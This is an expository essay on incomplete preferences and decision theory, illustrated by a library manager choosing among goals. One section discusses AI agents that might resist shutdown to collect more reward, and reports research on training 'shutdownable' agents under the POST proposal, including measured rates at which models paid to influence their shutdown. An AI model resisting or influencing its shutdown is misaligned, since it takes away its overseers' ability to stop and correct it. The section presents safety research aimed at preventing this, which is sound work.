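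Participants did much better at meeting their levels in a savings experiment where they didn't know whether their simulated life would be short or long or their future income low or high. They named a level for each case. If their choice guaranteed the level for the case that occurred, they earned that level, and otherwise they earned only a fee for attending. After the first round, nearly everyone chose a plan that met all their levels. But the scheme paid nothing extra for exceeding a level, so it rewarded exactly the behaviour the theory predicts. Güth defended the scheme by arguing that people care mainly about reaching their aspirations and much less about exceeding them, but that assumption is part of what such an experiment ought to test.

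## Choosing when some goals are not ranked against each other

The library manager can use target levels to choose between evening opening (H) and digitising the archive (D) only if one meets them and the other doesn't. If both meet them, she has to choose without a ranking, and how she should do that depends on why she doesn't have one.

### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent may have no preference between two goals because she has never compared them, in which case she should. She may have found them equally good, in which case she can toss a coin and lose nothing. Or she may have thought hard and still be unable to rank them.

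From the inside, being stuck can feel much like being indifferent. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used small improvements to tell them apart. Suppose the scanning firm offers to add a searchable index to the archive at no extra cost, and call the improved goal D⁺. The manager prefers D⁺ to D. If she had been indifferent between H and D, transitivity would commit her to preferring D⁺ to H as well:

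$$H \sim D \ \text{ and }\ D^+ \succ D \quad\Rightarrow\quad D^+ \succ H$$

So if she still can't choose between D⁺ and H, she was not indifferent. She can then make the improvement bigger until she prefers the archive, which gives her a rough idea of how wide the gap is.

The test doesn't rule out a preference she hasn't yet discovered. Someone who glances at two long restaurant bills may not know which is higher, even after a penny is added to one, but one is still higher unless they are equal. If the manager hasn't yet looked up how many readers asked for evening hours, she should do that before concluding that the pair is unranked.

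### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Incomplete preferences are hard to detect in experiments, because experimenters usually pay people according to what they choose, and a person with no preference still has to choose something. Cettolin and Riedl looked for patterns of choice that complete preferences couldn't easily produce in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). Their earlier working paper, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), gives the details of the basic design.

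Participants chose between two urns, each holding 100 balls that were red or black, and won 15 euros if someone drew a ball of their colour from the chosen urn. Nobody in the room knew the mix in urn B, which stayed the same throughout. Urn A had a known mix, which went from 100 winning balls to none in steps of five, making 21 choices. Each time, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

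Someone who thinks urn B has a 40 per cent chance of winning is indifferent only when urn A has 40 winning balls. Someone who can only narrow the chance to between 33 and 47 per cent has no basis for choosing when urn A has 35, 40 or 45, and may leave all three choices to the device. Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48 per cent left at least two choices to it. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 others for picking an obviously worse bet at one end of the list, but including them gave much the same result.

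Cettolin and Riedl then tested other explanations for repeated use of the device. If people were careless, or couldn't feel small differences, they should also have used it often when choosing between urn A and a certain 7.50 euros, but 90 per cent of those given that choice used it at most once. People who treat different probabilities as much the same might also use it repeatedly, but only 3 of the 17 repeat users distorted probabilities enough to explain their choices. When Cettolin and Riedl raised urn B's prize to 20 euros, people used the device at higher winning chances for urn A, as expected if people held a range of beliefs. They also used it 2.6 times on average, up from 2.1, though that increase could have been due to chance.

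Some people may like leaving a choice to chance. The 2019 article added an experiment to separate these people from those who can't rank the bets. About half of the repeat users behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, about a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. If those proportions carry over to the first experiment, only about a quarter of its participants showed clear evidence of gaps, rather than half.

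#### Hedging and guessing

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) used a task in which people can have no doubts about what they want. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each bet, a student stated what chance of winning would make a lottery as good as the bet, or gave a range of chances. If the lottery's chance fell inside the range, the student got the bet or the lottery with equal probability. Students could also split their choice between the two bets in any proportion.

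Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets is a hedge. One of them must win, so this wins half the time, whatever the shapes. A student with complete preferences may value that security, but hedging cannot explain every choice. Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for each bet. Offered a lottery with a 54 per cent chance of winning, she chooses an even mixture of the lottery and the left bet over the lottery alone, and does the same with the right bet. If her preferences are complete and transitive and she likes hedging, an even mixture of those two mixtures should also be at least as good to her as the lottery. But it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.25 = 0.52, which is worse than 0.54.

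Students divided their choice between the bets in 63 per cent of rounds. Indifference explains 32 per cent of those cases and hedging another 38 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent don't fit even very permissive models of complete preferences. Halevy and colleagues treat that share as a minimum estimate of incomplete preferences, since students who don't rank the bets against each other may still make choices that fit those models.

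The difference between a tie and a gap is especially clear in a comparison of a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles. The two pairs had almost the same areas, but students could judge the squares by one length and had to multiply two lengths to judge the rectangles.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of betting on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Rated both bets at exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
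| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Chose in ways complete preferences can't explain, even with hedging | 19% | 28% |

The students were about equally good at both tasks, but they tended to treat the squares as a tie and were more often unable to settle on a figure for the rectangles. Evening opening and the archive differ in far more than two dimensions, so the manager's difficulty is not surprising.

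#### Beliefs or tastes?

Gaps in a ranking can also come from not knowing what one wants. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had people compare money gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A program used their answers to predict their choice in a question they never saw, and paid them according to its prediction. Participants could therefore skip a comparison they didn't want the program to learn from, and report indifference separately.

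In the main sample, 39 per cent reported at least one gap, but gaps came up in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. The share reporting gaps was nearly as high among people who were sure how likely a verb was (36 per cent) as among those who weren't (43 per cent). Telling participants the probability didn't reduce this share either. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that most gaps came from people's uncertainty about how much risk they wanted to take. When they made the gambles more complicated, 76 per cent reported a gap.

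Halevy and colleagues point out that participants in this experiment couldn't teach the program that they wanted to randomize, so some may have skipped a question for that reason. Another rival explanation is that people have complete preferences but make random slips when reporting them. The objection to this in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) is that people's answers change systematically with how a question is presented. That rules out purely random slips, but presentation can also sway a person who has a real preference.

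Nielsen and Rigotti's data support a better reply. When forced to choose, 95 per cent of participants reversed at least one strict preference. The reversals by themselves might be errors, but people reversed most on the same questions that others declined to answer, so some comparisons seem to be hard for nearly everybody. True ties are also common. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found at least one indifference in the recovered preferences of 83 per cent of one group of participants, so an experimenter who records every hesitation as a gap in someone's preferences will count too many gaps.

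### Several utility functions that must agree

A preference relation with gaps can still have a precise numerical form. Robert Aumann's 1962 theory drops completeness, which he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", in a passage that Cettolin and Riedl quote. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves allowed that leaving some pairs unranked might be more realistic. In the form that Nielsen and Rigotti give to Aumann's idea, the agent has a set U of utility functions, and

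$$X \succeq Y \iff E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

where E is the expected value. If the functions disagree about a pair, the pair is unranked.

Two functions are enough to represent the manager's preferences. Both give the roof 10, the archive 5 and the branch 1, but one gives evening opening 6 and the other gives it 4. Both match every judgement she has made, but only the first ranks evening opening above the archive. If the searchable index raises the archive to 5.5, the two functions still rank it differently against evening opening, as the small-improvement test requires. An archive worth more than 6 would beat evening opening under both. Two goals are equally good only if each function gives them the same value, so a small improvement to one makes it better under every function. If the goals are unranked, a small improvement may leave them unranked.

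The economist Truman Bewley attributed the disagreement to the agent's beliefs instead. In his theory the agent has one utility function but a set Π of probability distributions, and X ranks at least as high as Y only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them. In the earlier example, evening opening pays 9 if the public comes and 2 if it doesn't, while the archive pays 5. If the manager thinks the chance of a good turnout is between 0.3 and 0.7, evening opening is worth between 4.1 and 6.9, so the pair is unranked. If a survey narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 0.7, evening opening would be worth at least 5.5 and would rank above the archive. Galaabaatar and Karni combined the two theories, so that the agent prefers X only if it has the higher expected utility for every utility function under every probability distribution.

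Robust ordinal regression uses the same unanimity test, but only because nobody knows which function is the agent's. In Aumann's and Bewley's theories, the whole set of functions describes the agent, and there may be no single function that does.

These theories save the manager no work if she has to write down every function in the set. For a bounded agent, they are more useful as a check for contradictions. If the manager can't think of any set of values that fits all her judgements, she has contradicted herself, whether or not she has left some goals unranked.

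### Best options and maximal options

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a maximal one, to which no other available option is strictly preferred. A best option is always maximal. With her original budget of 10, the manager has two maximal sets of goals, the roof with the evenings and the roof with the archive, and no best one. Sen illustrated the difference with the old story of the donkey that starves between two haystacks. If the donkey can't rank them, neither haystack is best, but both are maximal and either is better than starving. An agent that insists on a best option may end up doing nothing, which the manager ranks below every other plan.

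Choosing a maximal option is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, and any finite list has one as long as the strict preferences don't form a cycle. But this requirement can be too permissive. Suppose one of the manager's utility functions gives evening opening 10 and the archive 0, while the other reverses those values. Both give 4 to a compromise with a few evenings and a few boxes of documents. The compromise is maximal, since neither of the other options beats it under both functions. But a coin toss between the other two has an expected utility of 5 under both, so she should reject the compromise if she is willing to toss a coin.

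She still needs a way to choose between the maximal options that remain.

**Keep the current course.** Bewley proposed that an agent should depart from what it is already doing only for something it strictly prefers. If the manager has hired evening staff, she keeps them. The rule takes hardly any thought to apply, and it stops her from starting and abandoning the same work. But it depends on what happens to count as the current course, and it doesn't help if she hasn't started anything. It can also make her miss improvements. If she has D and can get D⁺ only by first swapping D for H, the rule makes her refuse the swap unless she looks further ahead.

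**She could pick at random.** A coin toss is quick, and staff on both projects may accept it as fair. She should toss once and stick to the result, because tossing again every month could leave her with two half-finished projects.

**Gathering information** helps if she can't rank the goals because she is unsure of the facts, such as the likely turnout. A trial month of evening opening might settle the matter, though the value of keeping options open meanwhile is a separate question. If she already knows how many people would come and can't decide how much they matter compared with old documents, a trial will cost her money without helping her decide. Nielsen and Rigotti draw the same lesson for people who can't choose an insurance policy.

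**She might apply a second criterion**, such as the worst case. Evening opening could be worth as little as 4.1 over her range of turnouts, and the archive is worth 5, so she would choose the archive. This criterion also puts D⁺, at 5.5, above D, which agrees with her existing preference.

Other criteria may leave her with a goal she likes less than one she gave up. Suppose she breaks deadlocks by choosing the goal with lower running costs, and these are 3 a year for D⁺, 2 for H and 1 for D. She can't rank H against either D⁺ or D, so she chooses H over D⁺ and then D over H. She ends up with D, the archive without an index, although she prefers D⁺, the archive with one. A second criterion is safe only if it ranks all the options in an order that preserves her existing preferences.

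### Trading down through a gap

The tie-breaker based on running costs is one way to arrive at the main objection to preferences with gaps. The objection needs only three options: D, the plain archive; D⁺, which the manager ranks above D; and H, evening opening, which she can't rank against either. Suppose she has arranged to get D⁺. The council offers to fund H instead, and she has no objection because she doesn't prefer D⁺ to H. A month later, the council offers to replace H with D. She doesn't prefer H to D, so she accepts that too. She has given up D⁺ for D and received nothing in return.

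If her preferences were complete and transitive, she would object to at least one of these swaps. If she objected to neither, H would be at least as good as D⁺ and D would be at least as good as H, so D would be at least as good as D⁺.

The manager is in a better position than the stamp collector with circular preferences, who preferred every swap and so had a reason to make it. The manager has no reason to make either swap, but no reason to refuse either. If she tossed a coin each time, she would end up with D one time in four. A defender of gaps can therefore say that nothing forces her into the loss.

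The philosopher Johan Gustafsson thinks this isn't enough. Suppose the manager can take D⁺ now or wait and choose between H and D. Her preferences permit each choice that leads to D, so she may rationally end up with D even though she could have had D⁺, which is better, for certain. Gustafsson argues that no set of rational preferences should permit this, and concludes that rational preferences leave no options unranked against each other.

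The argument needs the premise that what an agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on what it can still get. Without this premise, D might be permissible for a manager who never had a chance of D⁺ but impermissible for one who gave up that chance.

That premise is plausible, since D⁺ is gone, like money already spent on a half-finished roof. But it isn't obvious that every fact about the past is irrelevant in the same way. If she knows in advance that both offers are coming, she can compare the three possible results, see that D is worse than D⁺, and plan to finish with D⁺ or H. Under the premise, once she has H, she can no longer treat that plan as a reason to refuse D.

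### Remembering what one turned down

Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen defend agents with gaps by giving them a policy of never choosing an option that ranks below one they turned down earlier. The manager may swap D⁺ for H. She has then turned down D⁺, so when the council offers her D, which ranks below D⁺, she refuses and keeps H. The policy prevents her from ending up with something she ranks below her starting point.

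The policy achieves this without making her act against her preferences. She has no preference between D and H, so when she refuses D she isn't turning down something better. In a series of swaps, the policy never requires her to refuse a strict improvement, provided her preferences are transitive and stay the same. If she preferred D to H, she would also prefer D⁺ to H, and would have refused to swap D⁺ for H in the first place. Gustafsson's premise still counts against the policy, since the policy makes her choice depend on what she turned down, but someone who already thinks gaps are rational has little reason to accept a premise that turns harmless choices into a loss.

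She may need an exception to the policy for cases where evening opening is no longer possible and only the plain archive is left. Following the policy would then mean refusing the archive and doing nothing, which is worse. She should take the archive in that case, and she would have been unlucky rather than exploited.

#### What it costs

The agent has to remember only the rejected options that don't rank below another rejected option. For example, if it has turned down both D⁺ and D, it can forget D, because anything worse than D is also worse than D⁺. If values add up, no three of the manager's eight affordable plans are mutually unranked, so she never needs to remember more than two. An agent with ten goals that can hold in any combination might have to remember 252 options if it judges only that adding a goal to a combination makes it better.

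Forgetting is the more serious danger for an organisation. If the manager leaves after the first swap, her successor may face a choice between evening opening and the archive without knowing that anyone had offered an index. A short written record of rejected offers would protect the library. The thesis version of Leask's planning program GROVE has a similar weakness, because it ranks only what remains to be done and picks freely among its maximal futures.

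The record should list the offers rather than fixed verdicts about them. If the successor learns that the index software never worked, D⁺ is no better than D, and the successor no longer has any reason to refuse D.

#### Whether it completes the ranking

Once the manager has given up D⁺ for H, she always refuses to trade H for D, as if she preferred H. One might suspect that the policy gradually gives her a complete ranking, so that the original gaps in her preferences make no lasting difference.

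The following sequence shows that it need not. She starts with D, swaps it for H and later swaps back. The firm then offers the index, and she moves from D to D⁺. When the council offers evening opening again, she gives up D⁺ for H. The policy permits all four swaps because she never takes anything worse than an option she has turned down. But the swaps don't fit a complete ranking in which D⁺ is better than D. Under such a ranking, her first two swaps would make D and H equally good, so D⁺ would be better than H and she would not have made the last swap.

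So her choices remain more varied than a complete ranking would allow. The policy does narrow them, because she will now refuse D, and an agent that repeatedly faces the same few options may soon look as though it had ranked them all. This does the manager no harm, but it matters more to someone who leaves an agent's goals unranked because they want them to stay that way.

### Deliberate gaps and shutdown

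An AI agent that can achieve more by running longer may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. Such an agent does not rank trajectories of different lengths against each other.

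Suppose an agent collects coins. Under POST, it prefers two coins to one in a run of five steps, but has no preference between either of these and one coin in a run of two steps. This lack of preference must be a gap, because if the agent were indifferent, two coins in the longer run would be only as good as one. The gap is unusually wide, since no number of extra coins makes the longer run better than the shorter one. The hope is that such an agent won't spend resources on changing how long it runs, and so won't resist shutdown.

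To train such agents, researchers reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length, so it does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can at each one. They measure the result in two ways, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out. Neutrality is

$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

where Pr(l) is the chance that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. To calculate usefulness, one divides the coins the agent collects at each length by the most it could have collected at that length, then averages the results according to how often it chooses each length.

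*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, a 2025 journal article, reports that simple agents moving around a grid learned to be both neutral and useful. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to larger learning agents and language models. According to a June 2026 post of the same name, the grid agents were 11 or 17 per cent more useful in new situations than agents with ordinary training, depending on the learning method. Four language models became highly neutral and stayed close to the maximum usefulness. The researchers also gave the models an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The models chose to pay 5 to 20 percentage points less often after the new training than after ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points less often where influencing shutdown brought only a small benefit.

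The training carries over to some extent, but paying less often is a much weaker result than never resisting. The usefulness scores also leave out what the agent loses by stopping early. In Thorstad's example, an agent on a grid can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five. It can collect one coin in a two-step run and two in a five-step run. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent collects 1.5 on average, yet both have perfect usefulness scores because each does as well as possible for the length of its run. If the five-step run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this difference between their measure and usefulness in the ordinary sense.

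Thorstad doubts that the benefits of preference gaps outweigh their drawbacks. He argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and would comply even if its preferences had no gaps. This works only if the agent has learned to care about the right things, whereas Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if it hasn't.

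## Ranking goals whose value will be known only later

The library manager may not have ranked evening opening (H) against the archive (D) because she has experienced neither. Herbert Simon remarked that people don't know how they will like cheese until they have eaten some. If that is her difficulty, she may learn more from a year of evening opening than from any amount of thought, but she has to decide before the year begins.

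### What she may not know

An agent may not know what pursuing a goal will lead to. The manager can list a good turnout and a poor one as possible outcomes without knowing which she will get. If she has some evidence, she can assign probabilities to them.

The manager may also have overlooked a possibility, such as the university opening its reading room to the public. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) distinguishes this from giving an event a probability of zero. If someone remarks that the reading room might or might not open, a manager who had already ruled it out learns nothing, but one who had never thought of it may change her plans. Even an easily imagined event counts as overlooked if she doesn't think of it when she chooses.

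Or she may know exactly what will happen but not how much she will value it. If the reading room is full of people at nine in the evening, she might be delighted, or she might wish she had saved the documents instead.

These gaps in her knowledge need different remedies. A survey can improve her estimate of the turnout, and an outsider may spot a possibility she has missed. To find out how she will value the result, she has to try it or ask people like her who have. Some oversights do no harm. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a commuter who can estimate well how long each route takes doesn't need to think of every cause of delay. Records of how evening opening turned out at similar libraries would help the manager in the same way.

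### Keeping both goals open

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps models agents who are unsure of their future tastes, without requiring them to describe those tastes. Each agent ranks sets of options, knowing that it will later choose one option from the set it has.

Suppose the manager has 4 left after the roof and can either spend it now or wait six months. By then she will have one of two tastes, which she considers equally likely.

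| | If she comes to favour evenings | If she comes to favour the archive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to evening opening | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Commit to the archive | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Keep both open | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, if taste s has probability p(s) and gives option b the value $U_s(b)$, a set X is worth

$$V(X) = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{b \in X} U_s(b)$$

Keeping both goals open is worth 1 more than committing to either, so she should wait unless waiting would lose her more than that, for instance because the scanning firm's discount is about to expire. The advantage shrinks as she becomes more certain of her taste. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will come to favour the evenings, committing to them is worth 2.8, and waiting gains her only 0.2.

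If an agent knew her future taste, keeping two goals open would be as good as committing to the one she was going to choose. So if she strictly prefers to keep both open, she must be unsure of her future taste. Kreps assumed that a set of options is at least as good as any part of it, and that an option which adds no value to a set also adds none to any larger set containing that one. He proved that an agent whose ranking of sets meets conditions like these behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes and added up the value of the best option under each.

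However, more options are not always better. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the theory to agents who sometimes prefer to commit, because they expect to be tempted, because a commitment would influence other people, or because a long list is hard to think about. For example, a manager who expects the loudest department to get its way in six months might do better to decide now.

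The case for waiting may also weaken with time. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) assumes a form of consistency over time and derives that the range of tastes an agent might come to have can shrink but never grow. This suits someone who is gradually finding out which of several known tastes she has, but not someone who discovers a taste she had never imagined.

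### Whether this brings foresight back in

Kreps derived the agent's possible future tastes from its choices, so he didn't assume that the agent had listed them. But the agent still behaves as if it knew every taste it might come to have, so it seems much like the omniscient agent that a preference relation was supposed to replace.

Different lists of tastes can fit the same choices, which is one reason not to take the derived tastes literally. An example from Dekel and colleagues works for the manager if we add an evening café (C) to H and D and suppose that she always prefers to keep more goals open. In the first list, each of three tastes gives 2 to a different goal and 1 to the other two. A set's score is the sum of the best value available under each taste, so sets of one, two and three goals score 4, 5 and 6. In the second list, each of three tastes gives 2 to one goal, 1 to another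 and 0 to the last, and each goal gets each value once across the three tastes. The sets now score 3, 5 and 6, which puts them in the same order.

Dekel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by letting the agent rank sets of lotteries. Suppose the manager can keep open H or a coin toss between D and C, and is offered a coin toss between H and D as an extra option. If she has clear favourites and is indifferent among the rest, the extra option never helps, and both sets score 5. If her tastes give the three goals scores of 2, 1 and 0, the extra option can raise the set's score from 4.5 to 5. Whether she would pay for it therefore shows which list fits her. As long as each future taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, her preferences over sets of lotteries determine an essentially unique list.

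Even then, her choices may not show how likely she thinks each taste is. In the original example, she could instead give the taste for evenings a probability of ¾ and values of 2 and ⅔, and the taste for the archive a probability of ¼ and values of 2 and 6. Each value times its probability is the same as before, so every set is worth the same. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) adds circumstances that anyone can observe. In its model, the agent's beliefs about her tastes vary with these circumstances, but the values under each taste don't. So if the manager cares more about keeping the archive open once there has been a flood, her beliefs about her tastes must have changed.

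Dekel and colleagues considered whether an agent who foresees every possible payoff really faces anything unforeseen, and left the question open. She might never have thought of the university's reading room but still expect that something could make evening opening worth less to her. On this reading, she considers a range of possible results in place of the events she can't list. On the other reading, she has no such range in mind, and the tastes are only a summary of her choices.

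On the second reading, the manager doesn't have to foresee her future tastes, but an analyst needs a complete ranking of sets of goals to derive them. Even four goals form 15 non-empty sets, not counting lotteries. But the manager can use the idea without the theorem. She can judge that she would rather keep H and D open for six months than commit to either, without ranking any other sets or naming any future tastes.

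### Possibilities that nobody has considered

Noticing an overlooked possibility can reverse a choice. In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues imagine someone who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, while saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. Investing is worth 10, unless there is a revolution, when it is worth −100. If the chance of rain is 50 per cent, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average and saving is worth 4. Someone who thinks only about the weather will therefore invest. But if a revolution has a probability of p, investing is worth 10 − 110p on average, so the umbrella is the better choice once p exceeds about 4 per cent.

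The survey reports two ways to describe such an investor. Modica, Rustichini and Tallon suggested that people assume a default for a fact they haven't considered, in this case that there will be no revolution. Paolo Ghirardato let an action lead to a set of possible results, so that investing yields "either 10 or −100" whatever the weather. The set is a more accurate description for someone who suspects that something is missing, but she still has to decide what the set is worth.

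The usual models of knowledge cannot represent this kind of ignorance. In them, a person knows whatever is true in every possible state of the world. Suppose the manager is unaware of the reading room. She can't know that she is unaware of it in particular, because she would have to have thought of it. This is true in every state, so the models imply that she knows she doesn't know she is unaware of the reading room. But someone who is unaware of the reading room is also unaware of being unaware of it, so she can't know this. Dekel and colleagues trace the contradiction to using the same list of states for the analyst's view of the world and the agent's.

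The manager can protect herself without knowing what she has missed. One advantage of short contracts is that people foresee the near future better than the distant future, so she might hire evening staff for a year instead of five.

When she learns of a new possibility, she has to give it a probability and lower the old ones. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old probabilities should keep their proportions. If she gave 0.7 to a good turnout at the library and 0.3 to a poor one, and now gives 0.2 to readers going to the university instead, the others become 0.56 and 0.24. This is reasonable only if she learns nothing about the old possibilities from the discovery. If the readers she would lose are the ones who would have filled the library, the whole 0.2 should come out of the 0.7.

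Learning can also change an agent's beliefs about what causes what. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent who has several theories of how the world works. After each observation, the agent multiplies the probability of each theory by the observation's probability under that theory, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the manager gives 0.8 to the theory that posters bring in readers and 0.2 to the theory that the weather does. After a busy week, which had a probability of 0.3 under the first theory and 0.6 under the second, her new probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓.

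If none of its theories allows for what happened, the agent switches to a reserve set of beliefs that it may not have expected to use. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the bounty, many escaped, and the number of snakes rose, which his original theory couldn't explain.

An agent can also hold a false theory forever. In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun won't rise otherwise. Every sunrise confirms the belief, and nobody ever skips the ritual to test it. Similarly, a manager who is sure that nobody would come in the evenings never opens then, so she never finds out whether she is right.

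### Experiences that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know the value of some experiences in advance. Someone who has never seen colour can't know what seeing it is like. Some of these experiences, such as becoming a parent, can also change what a person cares about. Someone calculating the expected value of having a child doesn't know what number to give life as a parent, and has no obvious reason to use her present values rather than the ones she would acquire.

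Paul proposed that such a person should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become. She may reasonably choose to find out, or to stay as she is. This explains how some people decide to have children, but it doesn't help much in ranking several unfamiliar goals, because each offers a discovery, and wanting to discover something doesn't determine how much to give up for it.

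One reply is that people can learn how much they would value an experience without being able to imagine it. Richard Pettigrew treats the agent's future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose a woman judges from people like her that she has a 60 per cent chance of valuing parenthood at 8 and a 40 per cent chance of valuing it at 1. Its expected value is then 5.2, slightly above the 5 she gives her present life. Paul doubts that statistics about other people show how any one person will respond, and objects to letting them replace that person's own view of her future. The doubt about statistics matters here because parenthood has the higher expected value only if the chance of the good result exceeds about 57 per cent. The doubt is a reason to be cautious about the estimate, but it doesn't prove that she can't make one.

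Even an agent who could predict perfectly how her values will change would have to decide how much her present and future values should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposed using a weighted average of the values that a person holds at different times. Suppose a woman now values parenthood at 2 and her present life at 6. If she became a parent, she would value parenthood at 10, and if she didn't, she would still value her present life at 6. If her future self's values get weight w, parenthood is worth 2(1 − w) + 10w = 2 + 8w, so it ranks above her present life when w is greater than ½. This makes the disagreement precise, but she still has to choose w, and her present and future selves may disagree about that too.

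How much weight the new values should get surely depends on how they would come about. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) discusses two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, someone excited about an expensive holiday can book it now or sleep on it, with a 50 per cent chance of no longer thinking it worth the price. In the other, someone at a market who doesn't want to buy anything can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, with a 50 per cent chance of being talked into buying. The decision trees are identical, but it seems wise to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers. Cadilhac and colleagues explain the difference by adding a preference for not acting on impulse. A night's sleep is likely to improve the traveller's judgement, whereas the hawkers want to bypass the shopper's.

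### Changed beliefs and changed tastes

When experience changes the manager's mind, she should first check whether her preferences have changed or only her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they think it prevents cavities. If they stop believing that, they may drop the preference, though they want healthy teeth as much as ever. Richard Jeffrey's theory describes such changes by keeping the value of every complete world fixed. After learning A, the agent values X as much as she previously valued X and A together. In the library example, evening opening was worth 6.9 to the manager when the turnout was uncertain. If she learns that the public will come, its value to her becomes 9, which she had already assigned to that case.

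The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices, income and information can explain a wide range of apparent changes in taste, including addiction and fashion. But some cases are hard to explain that way. Cadilhac and colleagues imagine a smoker who quits for the sake of a healthy and peaceful life while still wanting a cigarette. Months later the craving has turned into disgust, although the ex-smoker has learned nothing new about smoking.

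Beliefs also affect which preferences an agent acts on. In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) note that an agent may not adopt a desire as a goal because it believes it has already achieved the desire or can't achieve it, or because a more important desire conflicts with it. The agent doesn't need to change its ranking in any of these cases. If the council forbids evening opening, the manager should stop planning for it but keep her judgements about it, in case the council relents.

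Boella and colleagues also suggest a limited way for goals to influence beliefs. A politician seeking re-election believes that liberal policies reduce unemployment, that government spending does too, and that lower unemployment would get him re-elected. A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that liberal policies won't get him re-elected. He must stop believing either that liberal policies reduce unemployment or that lower unemployment would get him re-elected, and the evidence doesn't favour either belief. Boella and colleagues recommend that he keep the second belief, because he can then still try to win through spending. Keeping the first only because he would like it to be true would be wishful thinking.

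Their argument assumes that he loses nothing he cares about by trying. If he spends a lot and the link is false, he has wasted the money. A bounded agent could act on the more hopeful belief while trying requires few resources, but it should record that it chose the belief for that reason and not on evidence.

### Revising the relation

New comparisons can conflict with old ones. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who prefers mustard brand A to B and B to C comes to like C better than A. This doesn't determine whether B now comes second or last. If only her opinion of C has changed, the new order should be C, A, B.

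Cadilhac and colleagues built a general procedure on CP-nets, which are tables of conditional preferences. The agent accepts the new preference and removes as few old ones as it can to restore consistency. If several repairs are equally small, it favours those that remove preferences that depend on others. If there is still a tie, it keeps only the preferences that all the best repairs keep. The procedure is cautious but discards a lot. In a case like the mustard, the agent gives up both old judgements, A over B and B over C, and keeps only C over A.

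The manager can do better if she records her reasons. Suppose builders finish a large estate near the site of the proposed branch, and she comes to rank the branch (B) above the roof (R).

1. She adds the new comparison, B over R, with its reason and the date.
2. She looks for conflicts, which are chains of old judgements leading from the roof back to the branch. There are two, one through H and one through D.
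3. She withdraws the least supported judgement in each chain. She had ranked H and D above the branch because few people lived near the site, which is no longer true, so she withdraws both of those. Her reasons for putting the roof first still hold.
4. She reconsiders only the goals affected. The branch now ranks above everything else. The estate has no bearing on evening opening against the archive, so she leaves that pair alone.

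Without her reasons, she would have four equally small repairs, since she could break each chain in either place. No old judgement is kept in all four, so Cadilhac and colleagues' rule would leave her with only the new one. In a first set of answers, "B over R" would have been the judgement to recheck, but here she has a reason to trust it. Even so, it changes her choice from repairing the roof to building a branch, so she should check it carefully before spending 7.

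Cadilhac and colleagues prefer to give up dependent judgements. This is a reasonable guess when an agent has no record of its reasons, but a judgement with many conditions may be the one it has tested best. The origin of a judgement matters too. The encyclopedia cites Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like useless accessories so that he can sell them. He later loses his job, and the dealer offers him a car full of them. He remembers why he started liking them and doesn't act on the preference.

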